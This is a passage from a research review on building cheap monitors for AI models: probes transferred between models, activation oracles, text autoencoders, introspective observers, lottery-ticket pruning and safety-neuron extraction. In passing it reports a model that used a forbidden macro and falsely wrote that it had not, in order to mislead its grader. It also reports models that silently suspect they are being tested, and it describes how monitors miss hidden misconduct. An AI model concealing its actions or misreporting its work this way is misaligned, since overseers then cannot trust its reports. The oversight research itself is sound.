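| What the probe predicted | Ordinary probe trained on the same model | Anchored probe trained on the same model | Anchored probe moved from another model | Share of performance kept |
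|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, trivia | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.983–0.999 | 99% |
| Correct answer, trivia | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct solution, mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The first three columns of figures are AUROCs. The last column compares the two anchored probes after subtracting 0.5, the score for guessing:

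share kept = (AUROC after the move − 0.5) / (AUROC on the same model − 0.5)

For mathematics this is 0.280 / 0.318, or 88%. Replacing thousands of activation values with a few hundred angles reduced performance only slightly, but in mathematics the anchored probe did better than the ordinary one. Even after it was moved to the new model, the anchored probe matched an ordinary probe trained directly on that model.

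AUROC makes the transferred probes look better than they would be in use. Bakker and Louizos found larger drops in performance when they capped the false alarm rate at 10%, particularly in the safety task. An operator monitoring ordinary traffic would need a much lower rate.

A probe developed on Llama's 1-billion-weight model scored 0.948 when applied to the 70-billion-weight model on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A probe trained on the large model itself scored 0.960. Developers could therefore have done all the labelling and training on a model a seventieth of the size with only a small drop in score.

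This is strong evidence that the probe was using the large model's own computation. A probe trained and tested on the small model scored only 0.682, so the small model's activations would have been a poor substitute for the large model's. The small model seems to have been good enough for finding which pattern of angles goes with a correct answer, and that pattern was much clearer in the large model. But the result covers only one task and one model family, and recognising a correct answer is quite different from recognising deception.

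### When a moved probe fails

In the opposite direction, a probe moved from the 70B model to the 1B model performed near chance. Weak models were generally difficult to read with probes from other models. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, moved probes averaged 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the same model. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that test. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, but probes from every other model were close to guessing. This fits the idea that models converge as they become more capable. The problem matters less when a small model's probe monitors a stronger model.

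Other failures are more worrying because they involve newer and more capable models. Bakker and Louizos chose their probes using the original models, then tried them on OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes still predicted correct trivia answers, with AUROCs of 0.902 to 0.944, but were much less consistent at safety monitoring. Scores for OLMo, Gemma and GPT-OSS were 0.876, 0.726 and 0.669 on Toxic-chat, and 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 on BeaverTails.

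The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because a safety probe is harder to test on a model that rarely gives unsafe responses. Only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' responses were unsafe, so a test set of 200 prompts would contain roughly two to ten unsafe ones.

In the mathematics tests, a probe moved to GPT-OSS from another model scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785, so the model's activations contained the information, but not in a form the moved probe could use. GPT-OSS was the only model in these tests with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's weights. That might explain the failure, but so could other differences in design or training.

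A probe can transfer less well when the data changes along with the model. A safety probe developed on BeaverTails scored 0.651 when applied to a different model on Toxic-chat, while one developed on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 when applied to a different model on BeaverTails. The real conversations in Toxic-chat tended to lie further from the nearest anchor than the curated prompts in BeaverTails. An operator could perhaps use that distance as a warning that the anchors do not cover the traffic, although Bakker and Louizos leave reliable ways to predict failure to future work.

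An operator needs labelled examples from the large model to check whether a probe moved from a small one still works, just as after a model update. Moving a probe may therefore save most of the training labels but not the test labels. Once the operator has those test labels, training a new probe directly on the large model takes little extra effort. The method is most useful to people who cannot freely use the large model. For example, an outside group could develop a probe on open models, and a company could test it privately on its own model and data.

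Anchored probes may also need replacing less often. After two Qwen models were fine-tuned on refusals, anchored probes that combined all the layers lost less performance than ordinary probes.

### A small model reading the large model's reasoning

The experiments so far mostly concern moving a probe. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tests the other approach, in which one model's activations replace another's. The goal was to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning were important, meaning that the model could no longer reach the right answer without them.

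Researchers used five models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Each model solved mathematics problems, and the researchers ran its reasoning through every other model. They trained a probe on the reading model's activations to predict which steps had been important to the writing model. They didn't need a map between the two models because they trained the probe on the reading model from the start.

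For every pair of models, the probes did as well on another model's activations as on those of the model that wrote the text. Accuracy on the writing model's own activations was at least 80%, on a set where guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same text and prompted to classify the steps, reached at most 60%. A small model with a trained probe can thus detect more in a text than a much stronger model that is only prompted.

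A 1.5-billion-weight reader also needs only about a tenth of the computation per token that the study's 14-billion-weight model needs. That is far more than a probe on the large model's own activations needs, but the reader requires only the text.

This approach works when the text contains enough evidence. The readers had the whole problem and all the reasoning up to the step in question, and accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a model saw only the step. Any model that follows a proof can recognise a step that later steps depend on, but it is much less clear that a small reader could recognise a motive the large model never wrote down. Because the newest models write less of their reasoning, these readers have less evidence to use, as do all other text monitors.

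### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is an activation decoder that answers questions. Unlike a probe, it needs no new training for each new question, so an auditor might ask whether the model thinks it is being tested, and later ask something else.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes how the usual oracle, an extended copy of the model it reads, takes in activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each token of the text being examined. A program adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions, and the oracle continues as if it had computed them itself. Researchers train the oracle on activations and questions whose answers they already know.

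Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles work well in situations outside their training data, and that more varied training data improves them. In one test, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and an oracle recovered the word from the model's activations.

Results on more realistic safety questions are weaker. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examined cases in which a model changed its answer to please the user and then wrote a justification that never mentioned the user. An oracle could not reliably distinguish these cases from honest reasoning, and it could not identify what was missing from an incomplete logic puzzle. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it relied mainly on its own knowledge of the subject. If an oracle can already guess a plausible answer, the auditor cannot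 easily tell whether the answer came from the activations.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the very model it has to read can make it worse than training it on the original model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and compared three kinds of oracle. With the versions that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version that hid a different word recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a version that hid the same word did so 35% of the time.

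A linear probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations well above chance, but the oracle did not output it. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answer, so the training seems to have changed how the oracle turns the information into words. The effect was smaller in models that refused to discuss their secret, which all the oracles read poorly.

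These were artificial secrets in one small model. The results still suggest that anyone auditing a model that may hide something should compare its oracle with one trained on an earlier version, because an oracle's failure to find anything is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

### Descriptions without questions

Oracles depend on someone knowing what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a two-part decoder that describes an activation without being asked a question. The first part, which starts as a copy of the monitored model, turns one activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. The second, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reconstructs the vector from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first part for descriptions that make the reconstruction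 more accurate.

They measure accuracy as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The decoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where 0 is the score for always guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. This objective does not require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers start by training the first part, which writes the text, on ordinary summaries, and they penalise large departures from its earlier writing. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the text did not seem to be a secret code.

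Anthropic used these decoders while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The decoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. The decoder also helped explain a case of concealment by another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros (a kind of reusable program instruction), but the model used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading whatever system would grade the work, which the model never mentioned in its output.

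The decoder can also indicate when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Researchers applied the decoder to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the resulting descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which amounted to two sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

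The descriptions are often wrong in their details. Given a text about Korean history, for example, the decoder might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means. Such checking may take too long for a monitor that has to decide immediately whether to block an action.

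The amount of computation is another obstacle. A description can run to almost 500 tokens, so describing 50 activations from one response may require a model as large as the one under examination to write up to 25,000 tokens. That is reasonable for auditing selected transcripts, but far too much for monitoring all traffic.

### A model that observes itself

The observer role that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds to Qwen3.6-27B does not use a separate decoder. In training, the observer either predicts what the assistant will do with a prompt or explains a response shaped by a hidden instruction, such as "speak like a pirate". It can use all of the assistant's activations as well as the full text.

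The researchers compared the observer with other methods on five tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
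| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The gap between the first and last rows probably overstates the benefit of access to the model's own computation. The two larger models did much worse than an ordinary transcript monitor with no such training, so the training may have been a poor fit for them. The observer scored 0.079 higher than that monitor. When both could reason before answering, this advantage disappeared, with scores of 0.823 and 0.822.

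The activation oracle ranked below the transcript monitor even though it had access to activations. An oracle receives selected activations without the full context, and its answers may be guesses when the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only one monitored model, and the cheating test had only 40 examples, so the ranking could change.

As a side effect, observer training also made it more useful to ask the assistant directly about its behaviour, raising that method's AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892. The cause is unclear, but the two roles share weights, so training the assistant could also affect the observer. If training made the assistant deceptive, the observer might become less honest too. An independent small monitor avoids this risk because it doesn't share the assistant's weights.

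### Could a decoder be smaller than its subject?

None of these comparisons tests a small decoder. The oracles and the observer are full-sized, and the two larger models trained on the observer's data received only text. In the autoencoder, the part that writes the descriptions is also full-sized, although the part that turns text back into activations has fewer layers than the monitored model.

A copy of the larger model has an advantage as a decoder because it starts with the same coordinates and roughly the same concepts. A smaller decoder would first need the internal states translated, either through a learned map or through angles to anchors. The translation might discard information, as seems to have happened with the moved mathematics probe on GPT-OSS, or the decoder might lack the concepts needed to put that information into words. If the larger model's states represented an obscure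 weakness in an encryption scheme, a small decoder might at best report that they were about security.

That could still be enough for the first stage of a cascade, which only has to flag sessions that deserve attention. Researchers could test this by giving a small decoder the large model's activations and asking it about properties that a probe on the large model can already detect. They would also need to repeat the questions with activations from an unrelated text. If the answers stayed the same, the decoder would be guessing from the questions.

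## What do lottery tickets and pruning show about small networks inside large ones?

Lottery-ticket and pruning experiments show that a small part of a neural network can often learn a task as well as the whole network, so a small monitor could plausibly handle a narrow job. The experiments are weak evidence that a trained model already contains a small part that detects the model's own misconduct, because most of them retrain the part they keep and measure its average accuracy.

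### Finding a winning ticket

Researchers have long been able to remove up to 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the same sparse network usually did worse when they trained it from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested that these sparse networks had the wrong starting weights. They hypothesized that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same weights, in no more training steps.

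More exactly, let θ₀ be the full network's starting weights. During training, the network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on examples held back from training) at step j, with test accuracy a. A mask m fixes some of the weights at zero. Trained on the same data from what remains of θ₀, the subnetwork reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that there is a mask for which

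j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m keeps far fewer weights than θ₀ contains

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its weights happened to draw good starting values. They search for one as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
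5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so seven rounds leave 0.8⁷, or 21.0%. The best-known ticket, from a small network that reads handwritten digits, has 21.1%. The difference arises because Frankle and Carbin removed only 10% per round from the output layer. That layer has 1,000 of the network's 266,200 weights, so the share left is

(265,200 × 0.8⁷ + 1,000 × 0.9⁷) / 266,200 = 21.1%

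This ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy was highest when 13.5% of the weights remained, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. After fifteen rounds of pruning, only 3.6% of the weights (about 9,500) were left, and the subnetwork still did about as well as the full network.

The pattern of connections left by the mask was not enough to produce these results without the original starting values. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping the mask but giving the surviving weights new random values. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as these re-randomised networks and was half a percentage point more accurate.

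The starting weights matter less when pruning is lighter. Liu and colleagues removed up to 80% of the weights from a larger image classifier, VGG-19, and found that the pruned networks matched the original even when trained from fresh random weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the starting weights mattered once they removed much more, up to 98.5%.

### Larger networks and rewinding

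The method failed on larger networks trained in the usual way. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned VGG-16, a similar image classifier, to 1.5% of its weights. The full network was 93.7% accurate. The supposed ticket, which started from its original weights, reached 90.9%, and the same mask with fresh random weights reached 91.0%, so the original starting weights gave no benefit.

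To find out why, the researchers made two copies of a network with the same starting weights and trained them on the same data in different random orders. They then blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂:

blend = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1

If blends of the two trained copies are about as accurate as the copies themselves, both copies have ended up in the same region of good solutions. For all but the smallest network, blends of copies trained from the start did no better than guessing, although each copy worked well on its own. The order of the data had led the copies to different solutions.

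This sensitivity disappeared early in training, after about 3% of the steps for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for the much larger ResNet-50. The pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they too were insensitive to the order of the data. The researchers therefore changed step 4 of the method to reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. They call this rewinding. With it, they found sparse subnetworks that could match the full network's accuracy even for ResNet-50.

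Rewinding weakens the original claim, because the subnetwork now starts with some of what the full network learned in those first steps. In his later thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle says he finds these subnetworks retroactively, by training the full network, pruning it and then rewinding. The original hope was to save computation by training only the small network, which isn't possible if someone must first train the large one to find it.

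### Many tickets in one language model

Work on language models changed the starting point again. BERT, a Google model from 2018, first learns from general text, and users then fine-tune it for a particular task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reset the surviving weights to their values from just before fine-tuning, so its tickets kept much of what BERT had learned about language.

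The size of the smallest winning ticket depended on the task. In a test of whether two questions meant the same thing, a ticket with 10% of the weights scored 90.0, compared with 90.2 for the full model. For finding answers in a passage, the smallest ticket kept 60% of the weights. A mask found using BERT's general training task also gave a winning ticket on five of the ten specific tasks, at the same level of pruning. That mask therefore can't be isolating the part of BERT that does any one of those tasks.

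In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested subnetworks that ought to fail. They first removed the least important attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) and MLP blocks until BERT's score fell to 90% of its original level. Then they built "bad" subnetworks of the same size, mainly from the removed parts, and fine-tuned them from BERT's pretrained weights.

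The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across nine tasks. Always choosing the most common answer gave 0.42, and a subnetwork with random weights instead of pretrained ones gave 0.52. Subnetworks made of randomly chosen parts mostly matched the "good" ones. The choice of which parts to keep mattered more when the researchers removed individual weights instead of whole heads and blocks. The bad subnetworks then averaged only 0.51.

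Repeating the search also did not reliably find the same subnetwork. Across five runs that differed only in the random starting values of the final task layer, agreement on which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the method could have removed any of them with similar results. A researcher who studied the surviving heads from one run might mistake an arbitrary selection for the way BERT solves the task.

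### Good subnetworks without training

Some random networks contain subnetworks that perform well with untrained weights. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that a mask alone could make an untrained network up to 86% accurate at reading digits, compared with 10% for guessing. With a better method of searching for masks, they reached 95.3%. Ramanujan and colleagues then found masks that made larger untrained networks perform as well as ordinary trained ones.

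Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any simple fully connected network of width d and depth l, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it. Their random network had to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows like d⁴l². Pensia and colleagues soon reduced the width factor to one that grows like log(dl). Ignoring constants, for a target with d = 1,000 and l = 10, the first factor is 10¹⁴ and the second is about 9.

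The smaller factor is possible because even a few random numbers have many subsets. Suppose the target network needs a weight of 0.37. Ten random weights have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have about a million, so one of those subsets very likely has a sum close to 0.37. The mask keeps that subset and removes the rest. Repeating this for every weight reproduces the target network.

The proofs show that a large random network contains good subnetworks in roughly the sense that a large box of letter tiles contains a good novel. The information is in the choice of mask, and searching for that mask is a form of training, so the proofs don't show that a random network can already do the task. A big enough random network also contains a subnetwork that detects deception, if any network of the target's size can do so, but knowing that it exists doesn't help us find it.

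### Pruning large language models in one pass

Repeated training is impractical for a large language model, so researchers developed methods that prune a finished model once, with little or no retraining. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, prunes one layer at a time. It runs sample text through the layer, removes some of the weights and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output close to what it was. They used it to remove 50% to 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion weights. This took a few hours and made the models only slightly worse at predicting text.

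Wanda, a simpler method from the same year, scores each weight by

importance = |weight| × size of the input it multiplies

The input's size is measured on sample text. A weight of 0.5 that usually multiplies an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 that usually multiplies an input of size 20 scores 2. Removing the smallest weights, as Frankle and Carbin did, would delete the 0.1 weight before the 0.5 weight, although the 0.1 weight contributes more to the output.

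Unlike winning tickets, these pruned models keep their trained weights, so they are much closer to what a developer extracting a monitor would need. But they are still large. Removing half the weights of a 70-billion-weight model leaves 35 billion. A monitor a fiftieth of the original model's size would have 1.4 billion, which would require removing 98% of the weights. The sample text also influences which weights survive. If it contains no examples of an agent hiding something, the method may remove weights that matter only in such cases.

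### Do small updates mean small networks?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public language models before and after reinforcement learning. It reported that this training changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas fine-tuning on example answers had changed 85% to 94%.

The researchers then repeated the training in two cases, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models had slightly higher average scores than the fully trained models, 41.9 compared with 40.3 in one case and 72.2 compared with 69.8 in the other. Their weights ended up almost the same.

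However, the 5% to 30% figure depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so they would not have counted a 1% change to a weight of 0.001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a threshold proportional to the size of each weight. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning had changed 8% to 64% of the weights, still far fewer than fine-tuning on examples had.

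Rounding explains much of the remaining gap. Models usually run with weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calculates that a weight's BF16 value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value.

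The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small movements add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a training signal at each step, while about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a model with 30 billion weights, fewer than 1% of the BF16 values changed between updates, although the underlying update was not sparse. With finer rounding, 2.4% changed. Reinforcement learning therefore adjusts far more of the network than comparing the rounded weights suggests.

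Rounding does not explain where the visible changes occur, but the starting model seems to be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one middle layer, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. An auditor who compares a model's weights before and after safety training therefore can't assume that the changed weights are the ones responsible for safety.

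Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it may hardly matter which weights are trained. They selected 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained the selection with reinforcement learning on mathematics or a sorting task. They tried 20 random selections, and nearly all matched or beat training every weight, though any two selections shared few weights (an overlap of about 0.005). Performance held up reasonably well when they trained as little as 0.05% of the weights, but collapsed below about 0.01%.

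Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that this works because each reinforcement learning step can change the model's behaviour only slightly and in a few ways. In a model with 490 million weights, they estimated that the training signal had only about 44 important directions. A random 1% of the weights is 4.9 million, more than enough to move the model in all 44. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights on fairly simple tasks, so larger models or longer tasks may need more. Training also broke down more often than when all the weights could change.

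None of this produces a small network. The frozen 99% of the weights still take part in every calculation, and the model would not work without them. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise say of their own results that changing few weights in a dense model still leaves a dense model. A developer could use the method to store a monitor as a small set of changes to an existing model, about 15 million weights for a model with 1.5 billion. That would save storage and some training memory, but running the monitor would take as many resources as running the whole model.

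### Does training select a subnetwork or build one?

Frankle and Carbin also made a stronger conjecture, which they did not test. They proposed that ordinary training finds and trains a subnetwork with good starting weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subnetworks. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have debated the conjecture because it affects when dangerous behaviour could arise. Abram Demski argued that some versions of it seem to imply that deceptive circuits are present before training begins. Training might then select one because it scores well, whereas a circuit that develops gradually might show warning signs.

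John Wentworth considers the conjecture implausible. He accepts that a subnetwork can recognise dogs, for example, once pruning has removed everything else, but argues that much of this ability comes from the pruning itself. Before pruning, the other weights also feed into the subnetwork's neurons, so those neurons compute something different. The full network may therefore have no neuron that carries the answer the subnetwork would give alone.

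Several experiments support him. When Zhou and colleagues kept the removed weights at their starting values instead of setting them to zero, their subnetworks lost their advantage, so setting the weights to zero was itself useful. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights did, so the tickets were probably not nearly finished at the start. The need for rewinding in larger networks also suggests that the important subnetworks emerge only after some training.

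Wentworth proposed a different kind of selection, based on the observation that the weights of very large networks move only a little during training. For a small change Δ in the weights,

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · (rate at which f changes with the weights at θ₀)

In his version, each possible change to the weights, Δ, is a ticket, and training picks one that fits the data. Every weight can move slightly, so the version doesn't single out any small subnetwork. Critics replied that networks restricted to this approximation perform considerably worse than real ones, even when the networks are simple, and that the approximation probably doesn't describe current language models.

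*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives some support to selection, but only after pretraining. Gan and Isola made many random changes to a pretrained model's weights, kept the versions that did best on a task and had them vote on answers. This method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. In large, well-trained models, a substantial share of nearby weight settings were good at particular tasks, while in small or poorly trained models such settings were extremely rare. Much of what looks like learning in later training may therefore be selection among abilities that small changes to the pretrained weights can produce. But Gan and Isola selected whole models, so their experiment doesn't show that any of these abilities occupies a separable part of the network.

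### From tickets to monitors

The argument for extracting a monitor from a large model is that the monitor would reuse what the large model has learned. The original lottery ticket method discards almost all of that learning because it resets the weights and keeps only the mask. The resulting subnetwork might still become a good monitor, but it would have to relearn the task from labelled examples of misconduct. BERT's tickets and one-shot pruned models are more relevant precedents because they keep pretrained or fully trained weights.

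Even then, a subnetwork can match the full model's accuracy without computing the answer in the same way. Frankle and colleagues' two copies were about equally accurate, yet blending them produced a useless network. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models that can't be blended this way use dissimilar mechanisms. A failed blend is not conclusive in practice, because two networks can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. But if two full networks can reach the same accuracy by different means, a pruned and retrained one can too. This matters most if the monitor is supposed to reveal the large model's reasoning. A subnetwork that classifies transcripts correctly may be useful without revealing that reasoning.

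The abundance of tickets adds to this problem, because if many different subnetworks can do a task, one subnetwork's high accuracy doesn't show that the full model uses it. A subnetwork used as a monitor might therefore detect deceptive plans in tests but miss them later, if further training leads the full model to rely on a part that the monitor lacks. To establish that a model uses a particular part, researchers need other evidence, such as how the model's behaviour changes when they disable that part.

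Average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most for monitoring. In the BERT studies, a subnetwork counted as a winning ticket if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's, which meant within 0.5 points on one large task. Suppose one test case in 1,000 involves concealed misconduct. A subnetwork that gets all of those cases wrong but otherwise matches the full model loses only 0.1 points, so it still counts as a winning ticket. To rule this out, the developer has to score the rare cases separately, using a test set that contains enough of them.

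A winning ticket may also save less computing time than its size suggests. One with 21% of the weights does not run five times as fast on ordinary hardware, because the removed weights are scattered and most chips are designed for dense blocks of numbers. Removing whole heads or layers speeds up a network more reliably, but in BERT, Prasanna and colleagues could usually remove 10 to 15 percentage points more of the weights when they chose them individually. Finding a ticket also takes a lot of computation, since Frankle and Carbin trained their networks 15 times or more. Someone building a monitor already has the large model, but would still have to run most of those extra rounds of training.

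The results give some reason for optimism about small monitors. Large networks contain much redundancy, and narrow tasks often need only a fraction of their weights. Deciding whether a session deserves a closer look is a much narrower task than doing everything a chatbot does, though some misconduct takes a lot of skill to recognise. Pretrained weights also help, since even BERT's "bad" subnetworks did far better than random ones.

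Most of these benefits are also available without extraction, such as by fine-tuning a small pretrained model. Anyone proposing an extracted monitor should therefore compare it with a small pretrained model and with a copy of the extracted network that starts from random weights, both the same size as the monitor and trained on the same labelled examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with VGG-19, networks retrained from random weights matched those that kept their inherited weights, even with 80% of the connections removed. If a monitor's randomly initialised copy also matches it, the inherited weights did not improve the monitor.

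## Can a subnetwork cut from a model serve as its monitor?

Researchers have extracted parts of language models that can recognise harmful text or block harmful answers, in one case with about 1% of the model's neurons. None of these studies used such a part to audit the full model on open-ended behaviour. A part that faithfully reproduces the model's refusals would also miss any harmful request the model fails to refuse.

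### Keeping the early layers

The simplest way to cut a subnetwork from a model is to remove the model's last layers. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, tried this on several small models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. They ran each text through a model's first layers and trained a linear classifier on the resulting activation vector, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. They repeated this for every possible number of layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B's activation vector has 896 numbers, so its classifier has 897 learned parameters.

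They tested the classifiers on telling unsafe messages from safe ones and on detecting prompt injections, which they define as attempts to make a chatbot depart from its operator's instructions.

| Task | Layers kept | Share of weights kept | Best F1 | Training examples needed to beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 5 | 43% | 0.95 | 15 |
| Unsafe content | 12 | 64% | 0.95 | 15 |
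| Unsafe content | 24 | 100% | 0.95 | 35 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 31% | 0.96 | 900 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 64% | 0.98 | 55 |
| Prompt injection | 24 | 100% | 0.97 | 1,000 |

The F1 scores here range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over both classes. GPT-4o, which received no training examples, scored 0.82 on unsafe content and 0.92 on prompt injections. Removing half the layers did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered the number of examples needed, perhaps because the last layers mostly help predict the next token. A model cut to a single layer still keeps 31% of the weights, because the table that turns tokens into vectors is a large part of such a small model.

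The scores probably overstate how well the method works. The safe messages came from a collection of real chatbot conversations and the unsafe ones from a collection of harmful questions, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two collections apart by their style. The test would not have exposed this because its messages came from the same collections. An F1 of 0.96 from one layer also suggests that many of the prompt injections were recognisable from their wording.

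The researchers also cut up Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Its own answers scored 0.71, while a classifier on the first 12 of its 32 layers scored 0.96. Some of that gain came from training the classifier on messages like those in the test. Even so, a model's activations can separate safe from unsafe text better than its answers do.

Truncating a model saves less when the evidence a monitor needs appears in later layers. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 safety neurons in each of three models and found almost none in the early layers. They were most common in layers 12 to 16 of the two Llama models, and most of those in Qwen2.5-7B were in layers 15 to 21 of 28. McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.3-70B read layer 31 of 80, so a monitor that kept the first 31 layers would still have about 27 billion weights. Cutting the model to a fiftieth of its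 size would leave only one or two layers.

If the full model is running anyway, a probe can read the same layer with almost no extra computation. A truncated copy is more useful for screening a prompt before the large model starts, or for monitoring a model that someone else hosts.

### Selecting neurons from every layer

A truncated model's classifier reads one layer, but other layers may hold additional evidence. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, therefore combine a few neurons from every layer. They use "neuron" for a single position in a layer's activations. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

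1. Average each layer's activations over all the tokens and train a linear probe to separate harmful text from safe text. The training minimises prediction error + λ × Σ|wⱼ|, where wⱼ is the coefficient of neuron j. The added penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful neurons towards zero.
2. Express the size of each coefficient as a share of the layer's total. Keep the neurons with the largest shares until the sum passes a threshold, η.
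3. Multiply the selected neurons by a weight for their layer, join them into one list and train a small neural network on it.

For example, if five neurons have shares of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two. The weight for each layer is

layer weight = (layer's F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

so the best layer counts fully and the worst not at all.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a threshold of 0.6 kept 571 of about 32,700 neurons, or 1.75%, and gave an average F1 of 84.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Keeping 4,214 neurons gave 85.8, and keeping all of them gave 85.7. Combining layers raised F1 more than adding neurons did. In Qwen3-4B, the best single layer scored about 79, while SIREN, which combines layers, scored 86.7.

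Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models, which developers fine-tune to classify harmful content. On four base models, SIREN averaged 85.6 to 86.7, while guard models built from the same four averaged 70.7 to 83.4. SIREN had an advantage because it trained on examples from all seven test collections, while the researchers used the guard models as released. SIREN also beat the guard models on a collection of reasoning texts that it had not trained on.

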